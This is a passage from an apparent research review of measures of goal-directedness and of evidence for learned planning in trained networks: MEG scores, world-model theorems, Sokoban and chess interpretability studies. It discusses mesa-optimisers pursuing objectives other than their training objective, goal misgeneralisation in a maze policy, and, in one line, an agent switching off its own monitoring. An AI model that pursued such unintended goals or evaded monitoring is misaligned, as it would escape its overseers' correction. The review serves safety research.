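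One experiment mixed random moves into an otherwise optimal policy. Another kept the policy optimal but made the task easier by extending the goal region from one square to four. The table gives all the scores for the second experiment and some for the first.

| Policy | MEG, known utility | MEG, unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal, 1 goal square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| Optimal, 2 goal squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
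| Optimal, 3 goal squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| Optimal, 4 goal squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |
| 10% random choices | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 30% random choices | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 50% random choices | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 70% random choices | 0.003 | 0.10 |

Both scores fall towards 0 as the behaviour becomes more random. The known-utility score falls surprisingly fast, to 2.4 with only 10% random choices, probably because a few random moves beside a cliff lose a lot of reward and this score depends only on reward. The fitted utility function still scores 26.1, so most of the behaviour was well organised. Judging this policy by the official reward alone would greatly underestimate how goal-directed it was.

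A larger goal region gives more policies a good chance of success, so success is weaker evidence that a policy is pursuing the goal. MacDermott and colleagues report that the known-utility score therefore falls as the task gets easier. In their results, however, it rises from 16.8 to 18.9 when the region grows from three squares to four, and they don't explain why. The unknown-utility score stays high because the optimal policy always heads for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts the policy better than the real reward does.

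The first row shows the weakness of the second algorithm. Its average of 34.3 is below the known-utility score of 37.8, although a network that found the real reward function would have scored at least as high. The problems are also very small, and MacDermott and colleagues expect that the calculation may be intractable in large environments. The calculation also can't rely on recordings alone, because the observer has to be able to try out other policies in the same environment.

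### A score for one environment

MEG measures how well a goal predicts behaviour in the situations the system actually encounters. A mouse that always turns right scores 0.69 if the cheese is always on the right, but the same mouse scores 0 if the cheese is on either side equally often. Two nearly identical policies can also get very different scores if they differ in their first move and so spend the rest of the task in different places.

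To test whether the right-turning mouse is pursuing the cheese, Kenton and colleagues would move the cheese and see whether the mouse adapts. MacDermott and colleagues suggest measuring MEG after such interventions, which might separate real goals from those that merely fit one set of conditions. MEG has the advantage of not requiring anyone to label some variables as mechanisms. In the mouse example, Kenton and colleagues' algorithm finds an agent only if the model includes mechanism variables, whereas the MEG score is the same with or without them.

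The observer still has to choose the target variables and how finely to divide them, so MacDermott and colleagues describe MEG as the evidence that a set of variables provides about a system's goal-directedness.

### No cheese, a black hole and two mice

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective, and they direct most of their examples at MEG. We can test each example by working out the score that MEG's definition gives.

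In one example, the mouse searches a grid that contains no cheese. Every mouse in this grid scores 0, meaning that none of them is goal-directed towards cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard argue instead that, because all strategies are equally good there, random wandering is indistinguishable from seeking cheese, and any agent counts as goal-directed towards anything outside its influence. They acknowledge the zero scores in a footnote but object that 0 is also the highest score available, which makes all behaviour equally goal-directed. That is true, but the level they share is zero. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) makes a similar point about utility functions that never vary. Assuming that a system maximises one leads to no false predictions, but only because it leads to no real predictions.

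The example shows that a score of 0 can't prove that a mouse doesn't want cheese. To find out, an observer has to put some cheese in the grid. This is much like Scheffler's problem of the cat at the empty mousehole.

In another example, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. If every route ends with the same utility, every policy has the same expected utility, so MEG is 0. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that the verdict depends on whether we say that the mouse affects the outcome, since its moves lead to different states along the way, but the score is the same whether or not the causal graph has an arrow from the move to the outcome. The score could be above 0 if the utility function also counted how long the mouse survived, but that would be a different goal.

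Rajcic and Søgaard's objection about *granularity* is stronger. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just something to eat. It might want the cheese now, or be content to own it and eat it later. Any goal can be made more specific by adding another condition, and they see no general way to tell the two versions apart.

MEG can distinguish between two goals if the environment includes situations where they predict different choices. Suppose a mouse chooses between cheddar and bread in half the rounds and between mozzarella and bread in the other half, and always takes the cheese. The goal "wants cheese" scores 0.69 per round. "Wants cheddar" scores only 0.35, because it predicts nothing when there is no cheddar. If cheddar had been the only cheese on offer, both goals would have scored 0.69. No finite set of tests can rule out every more specific goal, but an observer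 can test the distinctions that matter for a particular purpose.

In the last example, two mice move at the same time, and each can smell the cheese and see the other's decision before moving itself. Rajcic and Søgaard draw arrows in both directions between the decisions, which gives the graph a cycle. MEG requires a graph without cycles, and they conclude that mutual influence makes the calculation intractable.

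But if the mice move at the same time, each can see only the other's earlier moves when choosing its own, so the arrows run forward in time and there is no cycle. Jørgensen and colleagues model simultaneous choices this way. In their example, two people choose between opera and football, and each would rather go with the other than go alone. There is no arrow between their choices, but their policies depend on each other because what is best for one depends on what the other tends to do.

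We can therefore measure one mouse's MEG by treating the other mouse's policy as part of the environment. Suppose each mouse has an even chance of getting the cheese if both reach it. Going to the cheese then earns 0.5 on average if the other mouse goes there too, and 1 if it doesn't, while staying away earns 0. Since the scale of the rewards doesn't affect MEG, a mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19 whether or not the other mouse goes.

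Part of the objection still holds. If the second mouse learns from what the first one does, the score applies only to the second mouse's current habits. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a mouse that sees its rival walk away from the cheese and has to decide whether the rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. The computation needed to work out how two such mice would respond to each other can grow exponentially with the number of decisions.

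### Is a relative measure worth having?

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness describes the relation between a system and the model someone uses to study it, not a property of the system alone. They recommend watching how goal-directed behaviour arises in simulations with many agents.

Rajcic and Søgaard are right that MEG has no value until someone chooses a utility function, a set of variables and an environment, but this doesn't make the result a matter of opinion. A car's speed also depends on what it is measured against, and two people who both measure it against the road should get the same answer. Two researchers who make the same choices will get the same MEG, and they may be surprised by it. For example, nobody decided in advance that a policy with 10% random choices would score 2.4 for the official reward and 26.1 for a fitted one. Rajcic and Søgaard are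 open to using such measures as practical tools if researchers state their assumptions, so there is little to disagree about in practice.

Rajcic and Søgaard are equally sceptical about looking for goals inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learnt. The classifiers did no better than chance. They take this as a sign that networks can realise the same goal in too many ways for a classifier to recognise it. However, goals are especially hard to detect in raw weights, since networks with very different weights can compute exactly the same function. Xu and Rivera's classifier, trained on a language model's activations, did detect a difference in training.

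### One goal that fits, or many

When the goal is unknown, MEG uses the single utility function that fits best. Xu and Rivera instead measure how much more likely a policy is to arise from optimising for randomly chosen goals than from choosing actions at random. For simple goals, they use reward functions that give rewards in only a few places. These should also favour far-sighted policies, because a system may have to look many steps ahead to find any reward.

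For example, a robot moves between two rooms, A and B, and at each step it can stay or switch. If it has one fixed action for each room, there are four possible policies. Now give each room a random reward. The only optimal policy is to go to the room with the higher reward and stay there. There are two policies of this kind, one for each room. Each has a probability of 1/2 under this procedure and 1/4 if actions are chosen at random, so each scores 2. "Always stay" and "always switch" are optimal only if the rewards are exactly equal, so they score 0. The method thus favours policies that lead to the same place from different starting points, which Sommerhoff and Nagel called plasticity.

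For larger problems Xu and Rivera relied on trained classifiers, and it is doubtful that these measured the same thing. In their taxi game, they expected policies that search ahead to score higher than the policies they were built from. The scores were similar, and the classifiers were less confident about the policies that searched. When Xu and Rivera altered trained policies so that the taxi stayed in place less often, their scores rose. The classifiers may simply have been detecting how often the taxi stayed in place, as Xu and Rivera suspected, and they describe these tests as inconclusive.

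Researchers can also measure a group's goal-directedness by testing how well they can predict its behavior when they treat it as a single agent. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in all, who voted on how much pollution to allow. They then changed the citizens' preferences and tested whether a model that treated each country as a single agent could predict the new pollution levels. Compared with assuming that pollution would stay the same, the model reduced the prediction error by 89% when the median vote decided, and by 95% under a voting system that charges people for the effect of their votes on others. When a randomly drawn citizen decided for each country, the model increased the error by 9%. Whether treating a country as an agent improved predictions therefore depended on how the country combined its citizens' votes.

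### Information, survival and control

All the measures so far need a goal or a class of goals. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, start from continued existence, an outcome they can define for any physical system. They measure how well a system maintains itself by its *viability*, usually the negative of the entropy of its state. A living bird has high viability because its atoms must stay in one of relatively few arrangements, while dust can take almost any form.

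To find out whether a system uses information to stay in existence, they compare its viability with what it would be if someone scrambled the connection between the system and its surroundings:

- Moving rocks to different fields makes almost no difference to how many crumble within a year.
- A hurricane draws energy from its surroundings, but an hour after a move to another stretch of warm ocean under cool air, it would be doing about as well as before.
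- A bird that has hidden food for the winter would be much more likely to die if someone moved it to another forest, because its memories would no longer match the hiding places.

In their simulation, food lies in one of five places in a row, and an agent in the middle knows which. This information is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. The agent can reach food in any of the three middle places immediately, so it doesn't need to distinguish between them, and only 1.37 of the 2.32 bits help it to survive. Scrambling all the information lowers the agent's viability after five steps by 22.1 bits. The loss would be negative for a bacterium that sensed food and swam away from it, because the bacterium would do better without the information. This measure therefore gives seeking and avoiding opposite signs, unlike the basic version of MEG.

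The measure distinguishes the bird from the hurricane without requiring anyone to guess a goal, but it detects only goals that serve survival. A language-model agent that repairs software would score about 0, because its files last as long whether or not it finds the bug. Kolchinsky and Wolpert also admit that low entropy doesn't guarantee that a system remains the same thing, since a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy.

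The scrambling test works for other outcomes too. The mouse that succeeds 80% of the time would succeed only 50% of the time if we showed it a picture of the cheese from a randomly chosen earlier round. The mouse that always turns right would do as well as before, because it never used the picture.

*Empowerment* measures how much a system could influence what happens to it. It is the largest amount of information, in bits, that the system's actions could carry about its own later observations. A stone has an empowerment of 0 bits, and a mouse that can reliably reach either of two squares has an empowerment of 1 bit. If the floor is so icy that the mouse ends up on the wrong square a quarter of the time, its empowerment falls to about 0.2 bits.

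Empowerment measures how much control a system has, not whether it pursues anything. The mouse that always goes to the cheese, the one that always turns right and the one that tosses a coin all have the same empowerment, because all three could reach either square. A system with no control over an outcome also has a MEG of 0 for that outcome, but a system with a lot of control may not be using it to pursue a goal.

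## Does agent-like behaviour require agent-like internals?

All behavioural measures, including MEG, give the same score to any two systems that act alike, even if their internals differ. This would hardly matter if only one kind of internal structure could produce goal-directed behaviour. In 2019 Scott Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture, which is roughly a model of the world, a goal, and a search for outputs that the model predicts will achieve the goal. This is the *agent-like structure problem*. If so, anyone who sees a system succeed in enough different environments can conclude, without looking inside it, that it plans.

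In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, Wentworth (2022) asks whether systems that steer far-away parts of the world into a small set of states must have agent-like internals. A reader suggested two possible counterexamples, a nuclear bomb and a virus. The bomb reliably changes distant objects, but it could leave them in so many different disordered states that it hardly hits a small target. The virus is harder to dismiss, because it makes a whole population cough without planning anything.

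Garrabrant was willing to look for agent-like architecture in a system's history as well as in the system, so one could reply that whatever produced the virus had it. But this makes the answer much less useful, as it did with the bottle cap and its designer, because a virus made by a planner doesn't necessarily plan.

### A table with every answer

In 1981 Ned Block described a machine that converses by looking up its replies. Its programmers list every sensible conversation that could take place in, say, an hour. Whenever someone types a sentence, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. It could converse sensibly for an hour, but Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster, because the programmers had done all the thinking. He concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour. If we list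 moves instead of replies, we get a system that reaches its goal every time without representing the goal or comparing moves.

Such a table is very large even for a small task. In a five-by-five grid, an agent can start on any of 25 squares, the goal can be on any of the other 24, and each of the remaining 23 squares can be open or a wall. This gives 25 × 24 × 2^23, or about 5 billion, situations. Storing one of four moves for each takes two bits, so the table fills about 1.3 gigabytes. A table for a ten-by-ten grid needs about 3 × 10^33 entries. A program that searches for the shortest path takes only a few dozen lines of code and works for both grids.

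Block only needed his machine to be possible in principle, so its size didn't worry him. Size matters much more if the question is what kind of system engineers are likely to build or train.

### Excluding the table

Altair (2024), in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, proposes to exclude lookup tables by limiting the length of a policy's description:

1. Run every policy in a wide range of environments for *t* steps and measure its overall performance.
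2. Discard every policy that falls short of ideal performance by more than δ.
3. Discard every policy that takes more than *n* bits to describe.
4. Find out how much agent structure the remaining policies must have, on a scale from 0 for a lookup table to 1 for an ideal agent.

By agent structure, Altair means a world model that improves with observation, a planning module that uses it to predict the results of candidate actions, and a representation of values that selects among those results. The hope is to prove that every remaining policy π satisfies

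struct(π) ≥ 1 − ε(t, δ, n)

where ε shrinks to 0 as the policies run for longer and come closer to ideal performance. (The post prints this limit with δ going to infinity, but a shortfall has to go to 0.)

In Altair's setting, a policy receives one bit at each step, and a table needs a row for every sequence of bits it might have received. The table needs about 2 million rows after 20 steps, and more than the number of atoms in the observable universe after 300. The limit *n* must still be large enough to allow an ideal agent, or no good policy will remain. Another way to exclude a finite table is to keep adding environments until one produces a situation for which the table has no row.

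The environments must also be varied enough that simple tricks fail. In mazes without loops, following the left wall always leads to the exit, so success there is no evidence of planning.

Nobody has proved such a theorem. Altair calls the proposal "still not a conjecture", because performance, description length and agent structure all lack exact definitions. Altair also considers the possibility that no general procedure can determine whether a policy has agent structure.

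Even with those definitions, a limit on length would exclude huge tables but not short rules. Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, consider someone deciding whether to walk to work or take the bus. They argue that a table for such decisions would need an entry for every combination of weather, delays and goals, so a competent agent must encode how each feature affects the value of each action. In their example, exercise is worth 5 and getting wet is worth −10, so walking is worth 5 − 10*p* if the probability of rain is *p*.

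Suppose the bus is worth 0. Then the rule "take the bus if rain is more likely than not" leads to the same choices as the calculation, and it is shorter. Now suppose the person buys a good raincoat, so getting wet lowers the value of walking by only 2. Someone who does the calculation will walk whatever the forecast, while someone who follows the rule will still take the bus when rain is likely.

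### Would training produce a search?

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues defined an optimiser as a system that searches internally for outputs that score well on an objective it represents. They call a trained model that meets this definition a *mesa-optimiser*. They worried that such a model might pursue a different objective from the one its engineers trained it on, and considered what would make training produce a mesa-optimiser.

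One reason to think that agent-like behaviour requires agent-like internals is that models gain more from search as their tasks become more varied. Training can prepare stored responses for only so many kinds of situation, whereas a search can work out a response when a new situation arises. If training has time for 1,000 improvements and there are ten kinds of situation, it can make 100 improvements to the response for each. If there are 10,000 kinds, most get none, but an improvement to a general search procedure could help with all of them.

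Compression is another reason to expect search. Training methods tend to produce simpler solutions, and a short search procedure can replace a vast number of stored responses, as it does in the grid.

Penalising slow computation favours stored responses over search. A table needs one lookup for each move, while a search may have to examine every open square. A neural network with a fixed number of layers can carry out only a fixed number of successive steps per output, which limits how far it can search. Training also favours an internal search less if engineers have already supplied a search outside the network, as they did for AlphaGo.

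A network might instead learn thousands of rules of thumb that together look like search. A maze-solver could head towards the exit, avoid corridors that look like dead ends and turn back after passing the same corner twice. *What environment properties select agents for world modeling* calls this kind of behaviour shallow pattern-matching, where a system does what it learnt to do in situations that looked similar. The post argues that this fails when interpolating between a fairly small number of stored examples doesn't give the best behaviour.

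Many systems may combine planning with rules of thumb. For example, a chess program could look two moves ahead and then use rules of thumb to judge the resulting positions. Nobody can determine from general arguments how much of each a particular network has learnt, so researchers have begun looking for planning inside trained networks.

### Robust agents and causal models

Some theorems do let us infer what a system knows from how well it performs. Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published the *good regulator theorem* in 1970. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) point out that it shows only that some optimal controller responds to the system's state in a fixed way, which could be trivial, though people often cite it as proof that every good controller contains a model of what it controls. They prove a stronger result about agents that keep making good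 decisions when their environment changes, if the agents know what has changed but can't retrain.

The proof treats the agent's choices as bets. Suppose a mouse has to guess which side the cheese is on, and knows that it is on the right with probability 0.9. An experimenter who doesn't know this number tells the mouse that she will put the cheese on the left with probability *p* and otherwise leave it alone. The cheese is then on the right with probability 0.9(1 − *p*), so an optimal mouse switches its guess from right to left when *p* passes 4/9. The experimenter can calculate from that switching point that the original probability was 0.5 / (1 − 4/9) = 0.9. By changing other variables in similar ways, she can also work out which variables affect which others, including variables the mouse never sees.

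The theorem has demanding conditions:

- The agent must choose well after every *local intervention* on the environment, and after random mixtures of them. A local intervention changes a variable without taking the others into account, for example by fixing its value.
- The agent's decision must not affect the environment variables that determine its utility. A doctor's diagnosis can meet this condition, but a mouse that moves through a maze does not. Richens and Everitt expect that they could remove this restriction.
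- The best decision must depend on the probabilities in the environment. The theorem also allows for rare exceptions in which a variable's effects on expected utility cancel out exactly.

If the agent is optimal under these conditions, its choices determine a complete causal model of everything that influences its utility. If the agent is slightly suboptimal, its choices determine an approximate model, which may omit weak causal links. For small shortfalls from optimal performance, the model's error grows in proportion to the shortfall.

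### General agents and world models

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the environment the same and varies the goals. It assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that every state is reachable from every other, and that the agent sees the current state and follows a deterministic policy. The agent receives goals with up to *n* successive steps, and its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

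Suppose a mouse on ice moves in its chosen direction with probability 0.75. An observer has it press one of two buttons and then try 100 times to move right from the middle square. If it pressed the left-hand button, it meets its goal by moving right at most *k* times. If it pressed the right-hand button, it must move right more than *k* times. An optimal mouse presses the right-hand button if *k* is 50 and the left-hand one if *k* is 90. By trying every *k*, the observer finds that the mouse switches at about 75, and can infer that each move succeeds with probability of about 0.75.

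For the probability P that an action leads to a particular next state, Richens and colleagues prove that the observer's error is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

If P is 0.75, δ is 0.1 and the agent can handle goals with 101 steps, the error is at most about 0.065. With 10,001 steps, it is at most about 0.0065. The guarantee is much weaker for rare events, relative to their probability. If P is 0.001, the error with 101 steps could be nearly five times P, so even a competent agent may model unlikely outcomes poorly.

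The result doesn't apply to agents that are good only at reaching a state immediately after their first action. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can learn anything useful about the transition probabilities from such an agent's policy, even if the policy is optimal.

They also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's conditions. The extracted models were still accurate on average, and they were more accurate for agents that could handle longer goals.

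Two papers from 2026 drop some of the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) allows agents to act randomly and to see only part of the environment, as long as they always achieve more than half the best possible success rate. The threshold is above half because an agent that chose between two buttons by tossing a coin would achieve at least half the best rate, and its choices would reveal nothing about a world model.

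*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves that some tasks require memory even if an agent only has to perform well on average. Suppose two histories end with the same observation, but "yes" is 90% likely to be the right answer after one and 10% likely after the other. An agent that can't tell them apart will be right half the time on average, while one that remembers the difference can be right 90% of the time.

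### World models without plans

These theorems show that an agent has a world model, but not that it represents a goal or runs a search procedure. Richens and Everitt specify the utility function themselves, and the agents in the 2025 theorem receive each goal from outside. Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. Block's table could meet their conditions if it listed a good action for every goal and history, and an observer could then extract the same world model from it.

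*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) shows that an optimal policy reveals exactly *n* log₂ *m* bits about an environment with *n* states and *m* actions. This assumes that we start out knowing nothing about the transition probabilities and that there is a single, non-constant reward function. There are *m*^*n* deterministic policies that choose an action from the current state alone, and each is optimal in an equal share of the possible environments, so learning which one is optimal leaves only 1/*m*^*n* of those environments.

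For three squares and two moves, this comes to three bits, which is also the length of a table that lists one of two moves for each square. The policy's information about the world can therefore be just a list of moves, so Harwood and colleagues make no claim about what form a world model takes.

Cifuentes shows that the proof requires little planning. An agent that cannot tell states apart can still do as well as possible on the goals used in the proof by making one good choice at the start and then moving at random. It will eventually make all the required attempts, and there is no penalty for taking a long time. The agent only needs to know which of two outcomes is more likely, and it may achieve its goal without noticing.

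Nayebi's result about memory constrains a system's internals, since it rules out systems that treat certain histories alike. But as Nayebi points out, no theorem can guarantee that an agent makes distinctions its goals never require. DQN's key, which never left its corner during training, is an example.

### Which kind of definition is better?

A mechanistic definition can be used to predict behaviour in untested conditions. If engineers found that DQN chose its moves by comparing distances to the key, they could predict that it would still go to the key if someone moved it. Finding that DQN runs a search wouldn't be enough, because they would also need to know what it was searching for and what it assumed about the world. A behavioural test would show whether DQN still goes to the key only after someone had moved it. Success in many environments makes further success more likely, but the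 theorems don't guarantee that an agent will use what its policy encodes on a new kind of task.

Behavioural definitions are much easier to apply today than mechanistic ones. An observer can test any system whose inputs and outputs are available, including a commercial model whose weights are secret. A mechanistic test requires access to the internals, a way to interpret them, and agreement about what counts as a search. Even then, researchers who find no search may have looked for the wrong kind.

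Each approach also gets some cases wrong. A behavioural definition can't distinguish a planner from a lookup table that reproduces its behaviour, and it misses a goal that the system has had no opportunity to pursue. A definition that requires internal search would exclude a network that got round every obstacle with well-chosen rules of thumb, even though stopping it would pose much the same problem as stopping a system that searches. Internal search isn't sufficient for goal-directedness either, because a chess program could find the best move and then play a random one, and its behaviour would not be organised around winning.

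For these reasons, it makes more sense to use behaviour to decide whether a system is goal-directed, and to treat its internals as evidence of what it will do when conditions change. Dennett's reply to Fodor was similar. Evidence about internals is most valuable when a behavioural test would be too dangerous, such as giving an agent real control over its own monitoring to see whether the agent would switch the monitoring off.

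## Has planning been found inside trained game-playing networks?

Games are a good place to look for planning inside neural networks, because the rules are simple enough for researchers to say what a plan would look like. A network that plans works out a series of future actions and uses it to decide what to do now. Three kinds of evidence would support the claim that it does this:

- *A readable plan*: researchers can decode later actions from the network's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing an input, before it carries those actions out.
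- *A causal effect*: when researchers change the decoded plan, the network's behaviour changes to match.
- *Improvement with computation*: the plan gets better if the network has longer to compute before it acts.

Decoding alone is weak evidence of planning. Researchers usually decode with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict something from the network's activations. Suppose a network gets through mazes by following the left wall. The map determines its whole route, so a powerful enough probe could work out the route from any activations that encode the map, even if the network never computes more of the route than the next square. Researchers can guard against this by keeping the probe simple and comparing it with probes trained on the raw input or on an untrained network's activations. But even a simple probe may pick up information that the network never uses, so they also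 need to change the activations and see how the network's behavior changes.

### A Sokoban network with no built-in planner

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make a level unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained networks to play the game using only reward, without giving them the rules or a planning procedure. Their main design, called DRC, typically has three layers that run three times for every move, and it carries its internal state over from one move to the next.

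After a billion steps of training, DRC solved 99% of test levels. Networks with some built-in structure for planning solved between 56% and 84%, although a large conventional network reached 96%. DRC had trained on levels with four boxes, and its success rate fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven. It also did about 5% better on medium-difficulty levels when the researchers made it stand still for a few steps at the start, which gave it more time to compute.

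Guez and colleagues deliberately judged planning by such effects and not by the mechanism behind them, so their results left open the possibility that DRC had learnt a large collection of rules of thumb.

### Reading and editing the plans

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the activations of a DRC network. For each square of the board, the probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square and the direction in which it would next push a box off the square, with "never" as a possible answer to each. The simplest probes used only the 32 activations at the square's position in one layer, and were far more accurate than probes that used the board itself.

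Together, the predictions for the squares usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels, a short route appeared first, but it was blocked and a longer one replaced it. While the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, the decoded plans matched its later moves more and more closely.

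To test whether the plans affected behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They then added the pattern for "never" to the agent's activations along the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The table shows how often the agent solved the level by the long route, depending on which layer they edited.

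| Test | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent walks the long way | 95% | 90% | 99% |
| Same test with random patterns | 34% | 30% | 28% |
| Agent pushes a box the long way | 56% | 73% | 81% |
| Same test with random patterns | 32% | 31% | 4% |

Random patterns often worked too, so part of the effect may come from disrupting the short route. Such disruption can't explain most of the difference in the last layer.

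These levels were specially designed. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) tested similar probes on hard levels from a standard collection. The accuracy figures below are F1 scores, which penalise both misses and false alarms and have a maximum of 100. The last column shows how often editing what the probe read changed the agent's action to match.

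| What the probe predicts | Accuracy | Edits that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86 | 49% |
| Direction of the agent | 72 | 7% |
| Next box to move | 74 | 6% |
| Next target to fill | 54 | 5% |

Three of the four probes predicted the future fairly well, but editing what they read hardly changed the outcome. Only editing the box directions had a strong effect. The probe for those directions predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead. Edits using it worked in 82.5% of cases, counting an edit as successful if it got the box to move in any one of the three other directions without an obviously hopeless push.

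The same study explains why extra time helps. The network could solve some levels only with six extra steps. Without them, it put the first box on a target about four steps too early, which sometimes blocked the rest of the level.

The agent also sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduced its reward. During these circles, the decoded plan improved about 60% faster per step than at comparable moments in other levels. Making the agent wait six steps at the start eliminated about 75% of the early circles. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that most of the circles give the network time to finish its plan.

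### How the network builds a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the algorithm from the network's weights. The network's internal state contains 96 grids of numbers, called channels, whose positions correspond to squares on the board. Of these, 59 hold parts of routes. For example, a strong activation at some square in a "box right" channel means that the network plans to push a box to the right from there. As far as the researchers could reconstruct it, the network plans as follows:

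1. *Start.* Weights that respond to boxes and targets activate squares next to them in the route channels.
2. *Extend.* Other weights carry the activation one square further at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. They favour going straight on over turning.
3. *Prune.* Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations. These spread back along a blocked route and weaken it, so that another route can grow.
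4. *Choose.* Where routes conflict, the channels for different directions suppress one another, and the strongest wins.
5. *Act.* The network copies the box's route into channels for the agent's own movements, adds a path from the agent to the box, and extracts the next move. Once the agent has moved, its new position on the board cancels the completed step.

When two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, the network stores the later push in a separate long-term channel until it has completed the earlier one.

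Several experiments support this account. Erasing what the 59 route channels had stored from the previous step lowered the solve rate by 58%, compared with 11% for the other 37 channels. To test the pruning step, the researchers made the negative activations at obstacles positive. In the long-term channels, this stopped the neighbouring part of the route from fading in 85% of cases, and in one level the plan went through a wall.

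The account also helped fix a weakness. The network failed on zigzag levels larger than 15 by 15 squares because activations faded along the route. Multiplying the weights that maintain and update its internal state by 1.2 let it solve zigzag levels up to 25 by 25. The researchers separately trained four other networks, which developed similar channels and weights.

The reconstruction doesn't explain what determines when the network switches from one box to another, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the plan. The researchers found no clear role for 21 of the channels.

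Whether the algorithm counts as search is also debatable. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not generate several plans, evaluate them and pick the best, because they could not find a value for each plan in its activations. But the 2025 study found competing routes and a mechanism for choosing between them. Taufeeque and colleagues now consider the network a mesa-optimiser, as Hubinger and colleagues defined the term.

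However, the network compares routes crudely. When the researchers gave it two unfinished routes, 13 and 7 squares long and each two squares from completion, it chose the longer one, even though training had penalised every step. It normally prefers short routes only because they finish growing from box to target sooner, and it doesn't seem to store this preference as a value that it compares across plans. By a strict reading of the definition, which requires an explicitly represented objective, the network is at best a borderline case.

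### Look-ahead in a chess network

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a separate search program. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search program. The network has 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and it chooses a move in a single pass. Because it keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, researchers can test which squares matter to a decision.

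The study used about 22,500 chess puzzles that Leela's network could solve but a weaker network could not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, its choice of the knight move should already depend on information about h4.

The researchers tested this with *activation patching*, which replaces some activations with those from another run. They made a small change to the board that altered the best move, ran the network on the changed board, and copied the activations for one square into a run on the original board. In the tenth layer, doing this for the square of the player's follow-up move (h4 in the example) was typically enough to lower the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. No other square had nearly as large an effect on average, except the square of the first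 move and the one where the boards differed.

One *attention head*, a component that passes information between squares, often carries information from the square of the follow-up move back to the square of the first move. Setting one of its numbers to zero greatly reduced the network's odds of choosing the correct move in more than 10% of puzzles. A probe predicted the follow-up move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained network.

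This is good evidence that the network uses information about a future move. But patching only damaged that information, whereas Bush and colleagues replaced one plan with another and saw the agent follow it. The 92% figure also applies only to puzzles that the network solves and that have a single best line of play. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares different lines.

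Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested for look-ahead using 609 puzzles with alternative lines of play. Disrupting the network's processing of the squares in one line often made it choose the other. Cruz also found signs of look-ahead to the fifth and seventh moves, counting both players' moves, though the seventh seemed to be near the limit.

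The mechanism varied a lot with the type of position. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues identified mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved, as in the knight sacrifice. When the first three moves all went to different squares, no single head had a strong effect. Puzzles with such captures made up 83% of those in the 2024 study but only 47% of the collection they came from, so the study's results may apply more to sacrifices than to chess in general.

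Even when look-ahead finds the right move, the network may not play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, checked which move Leela's network would choose if it decided at an earlier layer. They found 8,648 puzzles in which the correct solution appeared partway through the network but the final answer was wrong. The look-ahead still seemed to work in these puzzles, and a probe could predict the follow-up move with up to 79% accuracy.

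About 87% of these puzzles required a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that its last layers favoured safe play too strongly. When they edited the activations to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 72% of the puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same edit corrected 519 wrong answers and introduced 129 new ones. Researchers who knew only about the look-ahead mechanism would have predicted the wrong move in thousands of positions.

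### Cheese or corner?

The earlier example of DQN and the key that was always in the same corner has a real counterpart. Langosco and colleagues trained a network to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in or near the top right corner. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) then studied what the network did when the cheese could be anywhere. Sometimes it went to the cheese, and sometimes it went to the top right corner instead.

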